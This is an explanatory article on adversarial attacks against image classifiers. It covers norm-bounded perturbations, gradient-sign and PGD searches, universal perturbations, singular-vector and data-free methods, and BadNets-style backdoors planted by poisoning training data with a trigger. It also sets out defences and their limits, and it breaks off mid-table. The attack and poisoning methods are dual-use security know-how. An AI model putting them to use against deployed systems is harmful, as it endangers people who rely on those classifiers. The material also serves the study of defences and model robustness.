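# Finding the small input patches and perturbations a classifier reacts to most strongly

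## The search problem: the largest change in output for a small change in input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a trained machine-learning model, calculated to change the model's output a great deal. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "banana" or "stop sign". Anyone with access to the network can search for the change that shifts its answer most within a set size limit. The result may be noise too faint to notice, or a brightly coloured square the size of a sticker. Related research studies backdoors, in which an attacker interferes with a network's training so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later produces a chosen answer. Triggers and the patterns found by search can look alike and have the same effect.

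By 2004 researchers had shown that adding well-chosen words to an email could get spam past a filter. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the work on deep networks in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an alteration that people could hardly see but that changed the network's answer.

### What a classifier computes

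The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled from 0 to 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

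The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), lecture notes from an MIT course, describes the search for a perturbation as holding the weights fixed and optimising over the input instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input guides this search. It has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, also computes this gradient efficiently.

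### Stating the problem

Write x for the image, y for its correct class, δ for the perturbation and ε for the budget, the largest size that δ may have. The search is then:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping is one way to enforce this. This version of the search is untargeted, since any wrong answer will do. A targeted search picks a class t and maximises its log-probability. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) states the standard problem in this form. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) regard the untargeted search as the weaker of the two, because it amounts to trying every target and keeping the easiest.

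The bars around δ stand for a norm, a measure of size. Four are in common use, and a small example separates them. If δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), then:

- L-infinity, the largest change to any pixel, is 0.4;
- L2, the Euclidean length, is 0.5;
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.7;
- L0, the number of changed pixels, is 2.

All four norms are still in use. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compared targeted and untargeted attacks under each of them on six models. None of the norms accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. For example, shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can be a large change under every norm but hardly visible.

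Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the target class and looked for the δ of smallest L2 norm that made the classifier predict it. The two versions of the problem are closely related, and the example below covers both.

### A worked example

If the score of a four-pixel image is a weighted sum of its pixels, with weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5), then adding δ to the image changes the score by 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ + 0.5δ₄, whatever the image was. Which δ changes the score most depends on how its size is limited.

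| Budget | Best δ | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity of 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| L2 of 0.1 | (0.093, −0.031, 0.015, 0.015) | about 0.32 |
| L1 of 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3 |
| One pixel, by up to 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |

Under L-infinity, each pixel can change by up to 0.1 regardless of the others, so the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full 0.1, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The gain is the budget times the L1 norm of the weights, 0.1 × 5. Under L2, the budget limits the combined change across all pixels, and the best δ is proportional to the weights. The gain is the budget times the L2 norm of the weights, 0.1 × √10.5. Under L1, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget at any pixel, so the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest weight. The last row assumes that the first pixel starts at 0 and can rise to 1.

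The first three rows can't be ranked against each other, because a budget of 0.1 allows a different amount of change in each. The L-infinity solution, for example, has an L2 length of 0.2 and an L1 size of 0.4. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects for this by multiplying the L-infinity budget by d^(1/p), where d is the number of inputs and p is the order of the norm. The gains are then 0.5 for L-infinity, 0.65 for L2 and 1.2 for L1, increasing as the budget lets the change concentrate on fewer pixels.

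The same reasoning applies to a real network once the gradient g at the image replaces the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for a small budget ε, the largest possible rise in the loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. L-infinity and L1 are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) derive a formula for the best δ from sensitivity analysis, the study of how errors in a system's input affect its output. Each entry of δ takes the sign that raises the loss and a size proportional to |gᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L-infinity the exponent is 0, so every pixel changes by the same amount. For L2 it is 1, so each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the pixel with the steepest gradient. The choice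 of norm therefore largely determines whether the search returns noise spread evenly over the image or a few strong dots.

Balda and colleagues also derive the smallest budget that can change the classifier's answer. Suppose the answer changes when the four-pixel score rises above zero, and the score is now −0.4. Bringing it to zero takes an L-infinity budget of 0.4/5 = 0.08, or an L2 budget of 0.4/3.24, about 0.12. The L-infinity perturbation in the table is therefore large enough to change the answer, but the L2 one is not.

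### From four pixels to a real image

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they moved every pixel up or down by 0.25, depending on the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. To a human observer, the perturbation did not look related to 3s or 7s.

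Their explanation depends on the number of inputs. If there are n pixels and the average weight has magnitude m, a perturbation within an L-infinity budget of ε can change the score by up to εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel is fixed, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this overstates the growth, because networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights. After accounting for that, the effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. They proved this for untrained networks of most common designs, and in their experiments the dependence on image size persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it.

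Random noise does less damage because its contributions mostly cancel. Of the sixteen ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.1, only one raises the output by the full 0.5, and the average change is zero. Szegedy and colleagues compared calculated perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. For one small network, calculated perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of them.

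A deep network is not linear, however, and its gradient changes as the image does. The gradient can still be a good indicator of how fragile a network is on average. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size tracked vulnerability closely, and they concluded that the linear part of the response dominates in practice. But the gradient at the starting image can miss the best perturbation for that image, because the slope there may be a poor guide to what happens further away. Mądry and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single step along the gradient. Finding the best perturbation takes many small steps, with the gradient recomputed at each.

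### Faint everywhere, or unrestricted in one place

"Small" has two meanings in this field. A perturbation can be faint, covering the whole image but changing each pixel very little, or it can be a patch, confined to a small area where the pixels may take any valid value. A mask m, equal to 1 on the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, specifies the patch's location. The altered image is (1 − m)·x + m·p, where x is the original image and p holds the pixel values of the patch, which completely replace the original pixels beneath it.

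In the four-pixel example, a patch over the first two pixels can raise the output by up to 4 by changing the first from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. A patch of the same size over the last two can raise it by at most 1. Position therefore matters for a patch, though it didn't for the faint perturbation. The L-infinity norm is no longer informative, since any patch that turns a black pixel white has the maximum value of 1. An L0 budget describes a patch better but still allows the changed pixels to be scattered across the image, whereas a patch keeps them together so that someone can print it and stick it on something.

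Brown and colleagues deliberately dropped the requirement that the change to an image be faint. They argued that many systems classify images with no person checking each one, and that a person who did notice a strange sticker might take it for art. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), on the synthesis of realistic patches, still defines a patch attack as one that is localised instead of spread over the entire input.

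### One image, or nearly all of them

For the linear score, the best δ is the same for every image. For deep networks it may differ between images, and the early searches computed a new perturbation for each one. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single perturbation could work for most images. They call a perturbation v universal if its norm stays within the budget and adding it changes the classifier's answer on at least a required share of natural images. That share is the fooling rate.

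"Universal adversarial perturbations" tested six networks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Each network had one fixed perturbation, computed from other photographs, which could change no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding it changed the predicted class of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the photographs, depending on the network.

The fooling rate counts any change of answer. When the attacker wants a particular class, the relevant measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs that end up in that class. This goal is harder, and further requirements add to the difficulty. Brown and colleagues point out that changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 image, 0.1% of the total, had been enough to fool a classifier on most images when the search could treat each image separately and accept any wrong answer. Their own patches needed to be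 significantly larger because they had to produce a chosen class on any image, at any position, and on networks not used in the search.

### Backdoors and triggers

Unlike everything so far, a backdoor requires someone to tamper with the network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test images. They define a backdoored network as one that passes this check but misclassifies inputs with a secret property chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

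The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a pattern such as a small square on each copy, changes the copies' labels to the class the attacker wants, and trains the network on both the originals and the copies. With handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary images, so the trigger would never appear by accident. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of stamped images did not get the attacker's label.

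They then tested traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs stamped with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It also mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence, in a photograph they took near their office after sticking a Post-it note on the sign.

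Later attacks use subtler triggers and do not always change the labels, but the core definition is the same. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes a backdoor as a hidden association implanted in the model that stays dormant until the trigger appears.

Gu and colleagues distinguish adversarial perturbations, which exploit what they call bugs in non-malicious models, from their own attack, in which the attacker introduces a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe the difference using features, the properties of an input that a model treats as evidence for a class. Someone looking for a perturbation has to analyse the model to find such a feature, while someone planting a backdoor adds the feature to the model.

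In the traffic-sign experiments, adding the yellow square to the signs lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so that network already reacted to the square a little. Gu and colleagues trained another network to give random wrong answers whenever the square was present, and the same square lowered its accuracy much further, from 86.4% to 1.3%.

A search finds whatever a model already reacts to, so it may not be able to tell a planted reaction from one that arose by itself. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data and the fourth weight in the four-pixel score rises from 0.5 to 20. The best L-infinity perturbation is still (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), because no weight has changed sign, although it now gains 2.45 instead of 0.5. A search limited to one pixel now picks the fourth pixel instead of the first, and so locates the trigger. But it would return the same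 pixel, with the same gain, if the weight of 20 had come from ordinary training images.

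## Finding the most sensitive directions: gradients, universal perturbations and singular vectors, from 2013

For a linear score under an L-infinity budget, the best perturbation moves every pixel by the full budget, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same rule to deep networks, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

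They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backpropagation pass per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that computes many gradients for each image. For a deep network the result is only approximate, but often good enough. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

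The approximation gets worse further from the starting image. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites a test by Kurakin and colleagues of the single step on ImageNet photographs. The error rate was around 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, so making the budget sixteen times as large raised the error rate by only about six percentage points.

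*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its gradient-sign version. Many networks are made of units that output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and its slope changes only at the borders between them. The image and its altered version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more borders than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. But the number of borders crossed does not measure how much the slope changes at each one, so the result is compatible with the finding of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that the linear part of the response dominates on average.

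### Many small steps, with projection

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with a series of small ones. The best-known version is projected gradient descent, or PGD, from Mądry and colleagues:

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move δ a short distance along the sign of the gradient (for an L-infinity budget) or along the gradient divided by its length (for L2).
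4. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is the projection. Under L-infinity, it clips each entry separately, so with a budget of 10, changes of 13, −4 and −11 become 10, −4 and −10. Under L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation and keeps its direction, so with the same budget, a δ of length 12.5 is multiplied by 0.8.

### One perturbation for most images

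PGD as described here finds a perturbation for one image. To find a universal one, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with v = 0 and go through a set of images one at a time. If adding v already changes the classifier's answer on an image, they skip it. If not, they compute the smallest extra change, in L2 norm, that takes the image plus v across the decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores. They add this change to v and project v back into the budget. A change added for one image can undo the effect on another, so they go through the set several times, until the fooling rate on it reaches their target.

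They compute the smallest extra change with DeepFool, an earlier method of theirs. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) write out the calculation in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. For each rival class, g is the current class's score minus the rival's, and w is the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the current class's score. If the scores were linear, the boundary with that rival would be g/‖w‖ away, and the smallest change that reaches it would be (g/‖w‖²)·w. If rival A trails by 2 and its w has length 4, while rival B trails by 1 and its w has length 1, the boundary with A is 0.5 away and the boundary with B is 1 away. The method therefore moves towards A, even though B has the higher score.

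The algorithm stops once it finds a perturbation that works, which may not be the smallest or the only one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it five times on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, shuffling the images each time. The five perturbations had similar textures but nearly perpendicular directions. The normalised inner product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.1 for any pair. A network therefore reacts strongly to perturbations in many directions.

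They computed their main results from 10,000 images, ten per class. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's answer on more than 30% of new photographs. The perturbations also worked across networks. One computed on VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, had a fooling rate of at least 53% on each of the five other networks.

### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

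The search above is about decision boundaries. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, maximise sensitivity itself, at a hidden layer. Write f(x) for the layer's outputs on image x and J(x) for its Jacobian, with one row per hidden unit and one column per pixel. For a small δ, the first-order approximation is

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x)δ

The perturbation δ that moves the layer furthest maximises ‖J(x)δ‖_q subject to ‖δ‖_p = 1. This δ is the (p, q)-singular vector of the Jacobian J(x), and the maximum is its singular value. The p-norm limits the change to the image, and the q-norm measures the resulting change in the layer. Because doubling δ doubles J(x)δ, one can solve the problem at size 1 and then scale the solution to the allowed size.

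The method finds a universal perturbation by maximising the sum of ‖J(x)δ‖_q^q over a batch of images. The q-th power of a q-norm is the sum of the q-th powers of the entries' absolute values, so this is the same as stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix J and maximising ‖Jδ‖_q.

That matrix is far too large to store. For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, it has about 7.7 trillion entries, which would take up roughly 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets use the generalised power method, an algorithm from 1974 that needs only products of the matrix with vectors. For p = infinity, each round has four steps:

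1. Multiply the current δ by J. This gives the approximate change in every hidden unit on every image.
2. Replace each entry c of the result with sign(c)·|c|^(q−1). A large q gives more weight to the units that change most.
3. Multiply by the transpose of J, which turns the values for hidden units into values for pixels.
4. Take the sign of each entry. This is the new δ.

Steps 1 to 3 compute the gradient of ‖Jδ‖_q^q with respect to δ, up to a constant factor, so each round is a gradient-sign step that uses the movement of the hidden layer instead of the loss. For other values of p, step 4 raises the entries to a different power and rescales them.

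Each round of the method moves the layer's output at least as far as the round before, but the method can settle on a δ that is not the best one. Suppose a layer has two units and an image has three pixels, with Jacobian rows (2, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −3), and let q = 2, so that step 2 changes nothing. The starting δ = (1, 1, 1) changes the units by 1 and −1, a movement of length 1.4. Multiplying these changes by the transpose of the Jacobian gives (1, −2, 3), and taking signs gives the new δ, (1, −1, 1). This δ changes the units by 3 and −3, a movement of length 4.2, and further rounds return the same δ. But δ = (1, 1, −1) would change the units by 1 and 5, a movement of length 5.1.

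Backpropagation can compute both products without constructing the matrix. For any vector u, the gradient of u · f(x) with respect to the image is Jᵀu, which is the product in step 3. Since Jᵀu · δ equals u · Jδ, differentiating it with respect to u gives Jδ, the product in step 1.

### What a large singular value predicts

Khrulkov and Oseledets set p to infinity and q to 10, and used 64 images to compute each perturbation. They scaled each one so that the largest change to any pixel value was 10 on the 0 to 255 range, and tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The best layer they tried gave a fooling rate of 0.60 on VGG-19, 0.52 on VGG-16 and 0.44 on ResNet50, a 50-layer network. Random noise within the same limit changes the answers of the two VGG networks on fewer than 9% of images.

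The method needs very few images. With 16, the fooling rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran the 2016 algorithm with 128 images, and it reached a fooling rate of roughly 20% in about ten minutes. Their own method reached about 60% in one minute with 32 images.

The singular values themselves were less informative. The table lists them, from the shallowest layer to the deepest, for the four layers that appear in the results for both VGG networks.

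| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 0.52 | 785 | 0.60 |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 0.39 | 1,275 | 0.33 |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 0.50 | 1,601 | 0.50 |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 0.50 | 3,064 | 0.52 |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value produced the most effective perturbation. In ResNet50, the first layer also had a smaller singular value than another layer (60 versus 139) but gave a higher fooling rate (0.44 versus 0.34).

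Khrulkov and Oseledets instead see a rough match between singular values and fooling rates across networks. They report that singular values are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet50, the same order as the best fooling rates. But the comparison covers only three networks, and VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 at all four layers in the table.

The mismatch arises partly because a singular value depends on the scale of the layer. In a network built from the units described earlier, doubling a layer's outputs and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them doubles the layer's singular value but leaves every prediction the same. A large change in a layer's output may also have little effect on later layers, or may not change the final scores enough to overcome the lead of the correct class.

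The tests across networks support the same conclusion. The perturbation computed on VGG-19 had a fooling rate of 0.60 on VGG-16, while VGG-16's own perturbation reached only 0.52, even though it was chosen to move a layer of VGG-16 as far as possible. Maximising sensitivity is therefore a good way to find a strong direction at a given layer, but the size of the maximum is a poor guide to which layer to attack or how robust a network is. Khrulkov and Oseledets had suggested, but not tested, penalising large Jacobians during training as a defence, and these results also weaken the case for it.

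Studies also disagree on which value of q to use when measuring the layer's movement. On VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets found the highest fooling rate, about 63%, at q = 5. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets tested a wider range of networks and found that lower values of q worked better for most of them, with q = 1 usually best. Both studies found that layers near the input gave the strongest perturbations.

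### Concentrating the change on fewer pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues adapted the power method to change only some of the pixels. In each round they keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering k over the rounds until 5% of the pixels remain. Using 256 images, they obtained a fooling rate of 94.6% on ResNet101, compared with 50.1% for singular vectors covering the whole image. On a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and processes them as a sequence, the rates were 52.5% and 26.0%. EfficientNetB3 was much harder to fool, at 15.2% and 13.5%.

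These comparisons favour the sparse version, because its pixels could change by the full range of values while the others could change by at most 10 out of 255. Changing 5% of the pixels can therefore produce a perturbation with up to 5.7 times the L2 length of one that changes every pixel by 10. Kuvshinova and colleagues also measured how many pixels the sparse version needed to match the fooling rate of the full-image version. On four networks it needed between 0.27% and 0.56% of the pixels, which makes its L2 length at most 1.3 to 1.9 times that of the full-image perturbation.

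### Searching without any images

A hidden layer also reacts to a perturbation fed in on its own. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, used this to compute universal perturbations without the training images. They start from random noise and feed it to the network as if it were a picture. They then adjust it to minimise

loss = −log(product of the mean activations of all convolutional layers)

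and clip it to the budget after each step. Multiplying the layers' activations worked better than adding them, since a product stays small unless every layer responds. The idea is that spurious activity builds up from layer to layer until it drowns out the features of the real image.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, refined the method and called it GD-UAP. They replaced the mean activation with the L2 norm of the activations, and halved the perturbation whenever the share of pixels at the limit stopped growing, so that later steps could still change it. In a second version they added the perturbation to random noise with roughly the brightness and range of real pictures, and in a third they added it to training images. The table compares fooling rates, in percent, on three networks with a budget of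 10.

| Perturbation | CaffeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 12.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Fast Feature Fool | 80.9 | 43.6 | – |
| GD-UAP, perturbation alone | 84.9 | 40.7 | 29.8 |
| GD-UAP, noise with the range of real images | 87.0 | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| GD-UAP, training images | 91.5 | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 93.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |

Real images more than double the fooling rate on ResNet-152 but add little on CaffeNet, which has only eight layers. Mopuri and colleagues explain that part of the difficulty without real images is a mismatch in scale. A perturbation fed in alone ranges from −10 to 10, but in use it is added to an image with values up to 255. A perturbation that strongly activates the network on its own may therefore have much less effect when added to an image.

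Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection to decide when to stop, so their method was not entirely without images. A perturbation made without the training images is also less specific to them. Mopuri and Garg computed perturbations on networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to networks of the same or nearly the same design trained on pictures of places. The perturbations' fooling rates changed by 4 to 19 percentage points, compared with 19 to 30 points for the 2016 method.

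Another way to handle the lack of data is to make substitute images from the classifier itself. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes how one group starts from noise and adjusts it until the network assigns it to a certain class with high confidence. The group then computes a universal perturbation from the resulting images, called "class impressions".

In practice, an attacker can use other photographs. Weng and colleagues trained perturbations with different loss functions under the same conditions and found that Microsoft COCO, another public photograph collection, worked about as well as ImageNet. They also found no significant difference between optimising the perturbation directly and training a generator to output it. For untargeted attacks, the highest fooling rates overall came from a loss applied to the network's output rather than a hidden layer, which makes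 the logits of the altered image as dissimilar as possible to those of the original.

### Training the perturbation against a changing network

Most recent methods maximise the average loss over batches of images, with a gradient step and a projection after each batch. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) add a step to this search. Their method, DM-UAP, makes the classifier harder to fool before improving the perturbation against it.

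For each batch of 125 images, they take ten small steps that adjust the network's weights to lower its loss, staying close to the original weights. They then take ten steps that adjust the images, also to lower the loss. Next, they update δ to raise the loss and clip it to the budget. They restore the original weights before the next batch. The adjustments to the weights and images start small and grow over the 20 passes through the data, because starting with large ones gave worse results. They aim to find a perturbation that exploits weaknesses common to many similar networks.

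When Zhang and colleagues attacked the network they had used for the search, the fooling rate averaged 95.9% over five networks. The 2016 algorithm reached 82.5%, and SGA, the best earlier method, reached 95.0%, which left little room for improvement. The advantage over SGA was larger when they used only 500 training images and tested each network's perturbation on all five networks. The average fooling rate was then 12.1 percentage points higher. The gain was 26 points for the perturbation computed on ResNet152, where SGA did badly, and averaged 8.5 points for the other four. With 10,000 images, the overall gain shrank to 2.8 points.

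Those five networks date from 2012 to 2015, but the search also works on newer designs. A perturbation computed on a vision transformer changed the answers of the five older networks on 54.6% of images on average, compared with 45.5% for SGA. Defences that clean up the image before classification reduced the effect. After a diffusion model removed noise from the images, the average fooling rate was 39.7% for DM-UAP and 37.8% for SGA. DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes to compute on VGG-16, compared with 28 minutes for the plain batch method.

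### Why one pattern works on most images

The smallest perturbation that fools a classifier on an image points toward the nearest decision boundary. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no small perturbation could cross most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a universal perturbation would then need an L2 length of about 20,000, the same as random noise, but the one they found had a length of 2,000.

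To find out what the boundaries have in common, they computed the smallest perturbation for each of many images, scaled them all to length 1 and put them side by side in a matrix. Its singular values fell off quickly, which means that most of these directions lie close to a small subspace of image space. A random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors changed the classifier's answer on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. A subspace of 100 dimensions out of roughly 150,000 therefore accounts for much of the effect. The universal perturbation reached 85% because the algorithm searches for the best direction.

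When the perturbation was added, GoogLeNet assigned most images to a few "dominant labels", although the algorithm had no target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space, so many images lie near one of them.

The patterns' appearance depends partly on the layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that several of theirs closely resembled published pictures of the images that most strongly activate an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet. Since most image classifiers learn to detect edges in their early layers, a perturbation full of false edges can disturb many networks and many pictures. The resemblance is not very surprising, because the published pictures were also made by maximising the response of a hidden layer. The network's design also affects the patterns. On the vision transformer, Kuvshinova and colleagues obtained a nearly regular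 grid that followed the joins between the tiles.

Searching for pixels that trigger one particular class can return recognisable objects. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) looked for a small set of pixels in an existing picture that would make a classifier predict a chosen class when pasted onto images of other classes. They optimised a mask over the picture and penalised its L1 norm to keep it small. When the pasted pattern covered 5% of the image, the classifier predicted the chosen class about 60% as often as it did for genuine examples of that class. Many patterns contained shapes related to the class, such as acorns or ants. Such shapes were likely because most of the source pictures were photographs of the class, but the search also found shapes when it started from a blank white picture. Zhao and colleagues think these patterns reflect what the network has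 learned well, whereas universal perturbations exploit regions it has learned poorly.

### Removing the shared weakness

Further training reduced a network's vulnerability to universal perturbations but did not remove it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued to train VGG-F, another of their networks, on images with universal perturbations added to half of them. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

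Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how evenly activity is spread within a layer. They applied the softmax function to the layer's activations and computed the entropy of the result, which is low when a few units dominate and high when many contribute equally. In the early layers, images with and without a universal perturbation had similar entropy. In the deep layers, perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation fed in alone. Sun and colleagues infer that a few strong features of the perturbation dominate the prediction.

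Their repair, Democratic Training, uses at most 5% of the training images. It alters each image to lower the entropy of a deep layer, then trains the network to classify both the original and the altered image correctly. It works without any universal perturbations or a guess at the attacker's target class. On seven networks, it cut the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 percentage points. On six networks, it also cut the success rate of a patch covering 2% of the image from 60.1% to 1.4%.

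But Sun and colleagues had computed those perturbations before the repair. When they ran the same search again on six of the repaired networks, the new perturbations succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, and 40.9% on the worst network. The average is far below the 81.3% on the same networks before the repair, but about eight times the headline figure. They believe the repair reduces the correlations between decision boundaries that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described, though they did not measure this.

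Another of their experiments casts doubt on low entropy as the cause. They changed the attack so that it also kept the entropy of the deep layer from falling. On one ImageNet network, clean images had an entropy of 7.1. An ordinary universal perturbation lowered it to 5.6 and succeeded 76.4% of the time. A modified perturbation left it at 7.07 and still succeeded 75.9% of the time.

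## Capping the size: clipping, tanh and rescaling, from 2016

PGD takes a step that may exceed the size limit, then projects the perturbation back within it. Another option is to compute the perturbation with a function whose output always stays within the limit, so the search can adjust the function's input freely. The function changes the gradient, which determines whether a pixel can still move after reaching its limit.

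Carlini and Wagner compared both approaches in 2016. They used them to keep pixel values in the valid range, from 0 to 1, and kept the perturbation small with a separate penalty. The same methods can enforce an L-infinity budget, since that also sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel.

### Three ways to keep a pixel within its limits

The first method, projection, clips pixels back to their limits after each step, as in PGD. The search computes the gradient at a point within the limits, so clipping does not alter the gradient. A pixel at its limit moves inward again as soon as its gradient changes sign.

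Carlini and Wagner warned that projection can work badly with momentum, where each step follows a running total of past gradients. Suppose the total keeps 90% of its value at each step, and a steady gradient of 1 has built it up to 10 while pushing a pixel against its limit. If the gradient then becomes −1, the total falls to 8, then 6.2, then 4.6, but it stays positive for six steps, so the pixel doesn't move back until the seventh.

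The second method leaves the variable free and clips only the copy that goes into the classifier. The search then minimises f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)), where f measures how far the classifier is from predicting the target class. If δ pushes a pixel past the limit, small changes to δ no longer affect that pixel in the classifier's input, so the derivative is zero even if lowering the pixel would help. Carlini and Wagner call this a flat spot.

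The third method is a change of variables. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either value. Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w, which can be any number. The derivative of the pixel with respect to w is ½(1 − tanh²(w)). It is 0.5 at w = 0, 0.21 at w = 1 and 0.005 at w = 3. The pixel therefore responds less and less as it approaches a limit, but the derivative never becomes exactly zero.

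### Testing the three methods

Carlini and Wagner tested each method with each of seven versions of f on 1,000 random instances, looking for the smallest L2 perturbation that produced a chosen class. For each instance they tried 20 values of the constant that weights f against the size of the perturbation, and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each value. Adam is a form of gradient descent with momentum that also adapts the step size for each pixel.

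The table gives the mean L2 distortion for four of the seven objectives on handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes. The success rate is in brackets.

| Objective | Tanh | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
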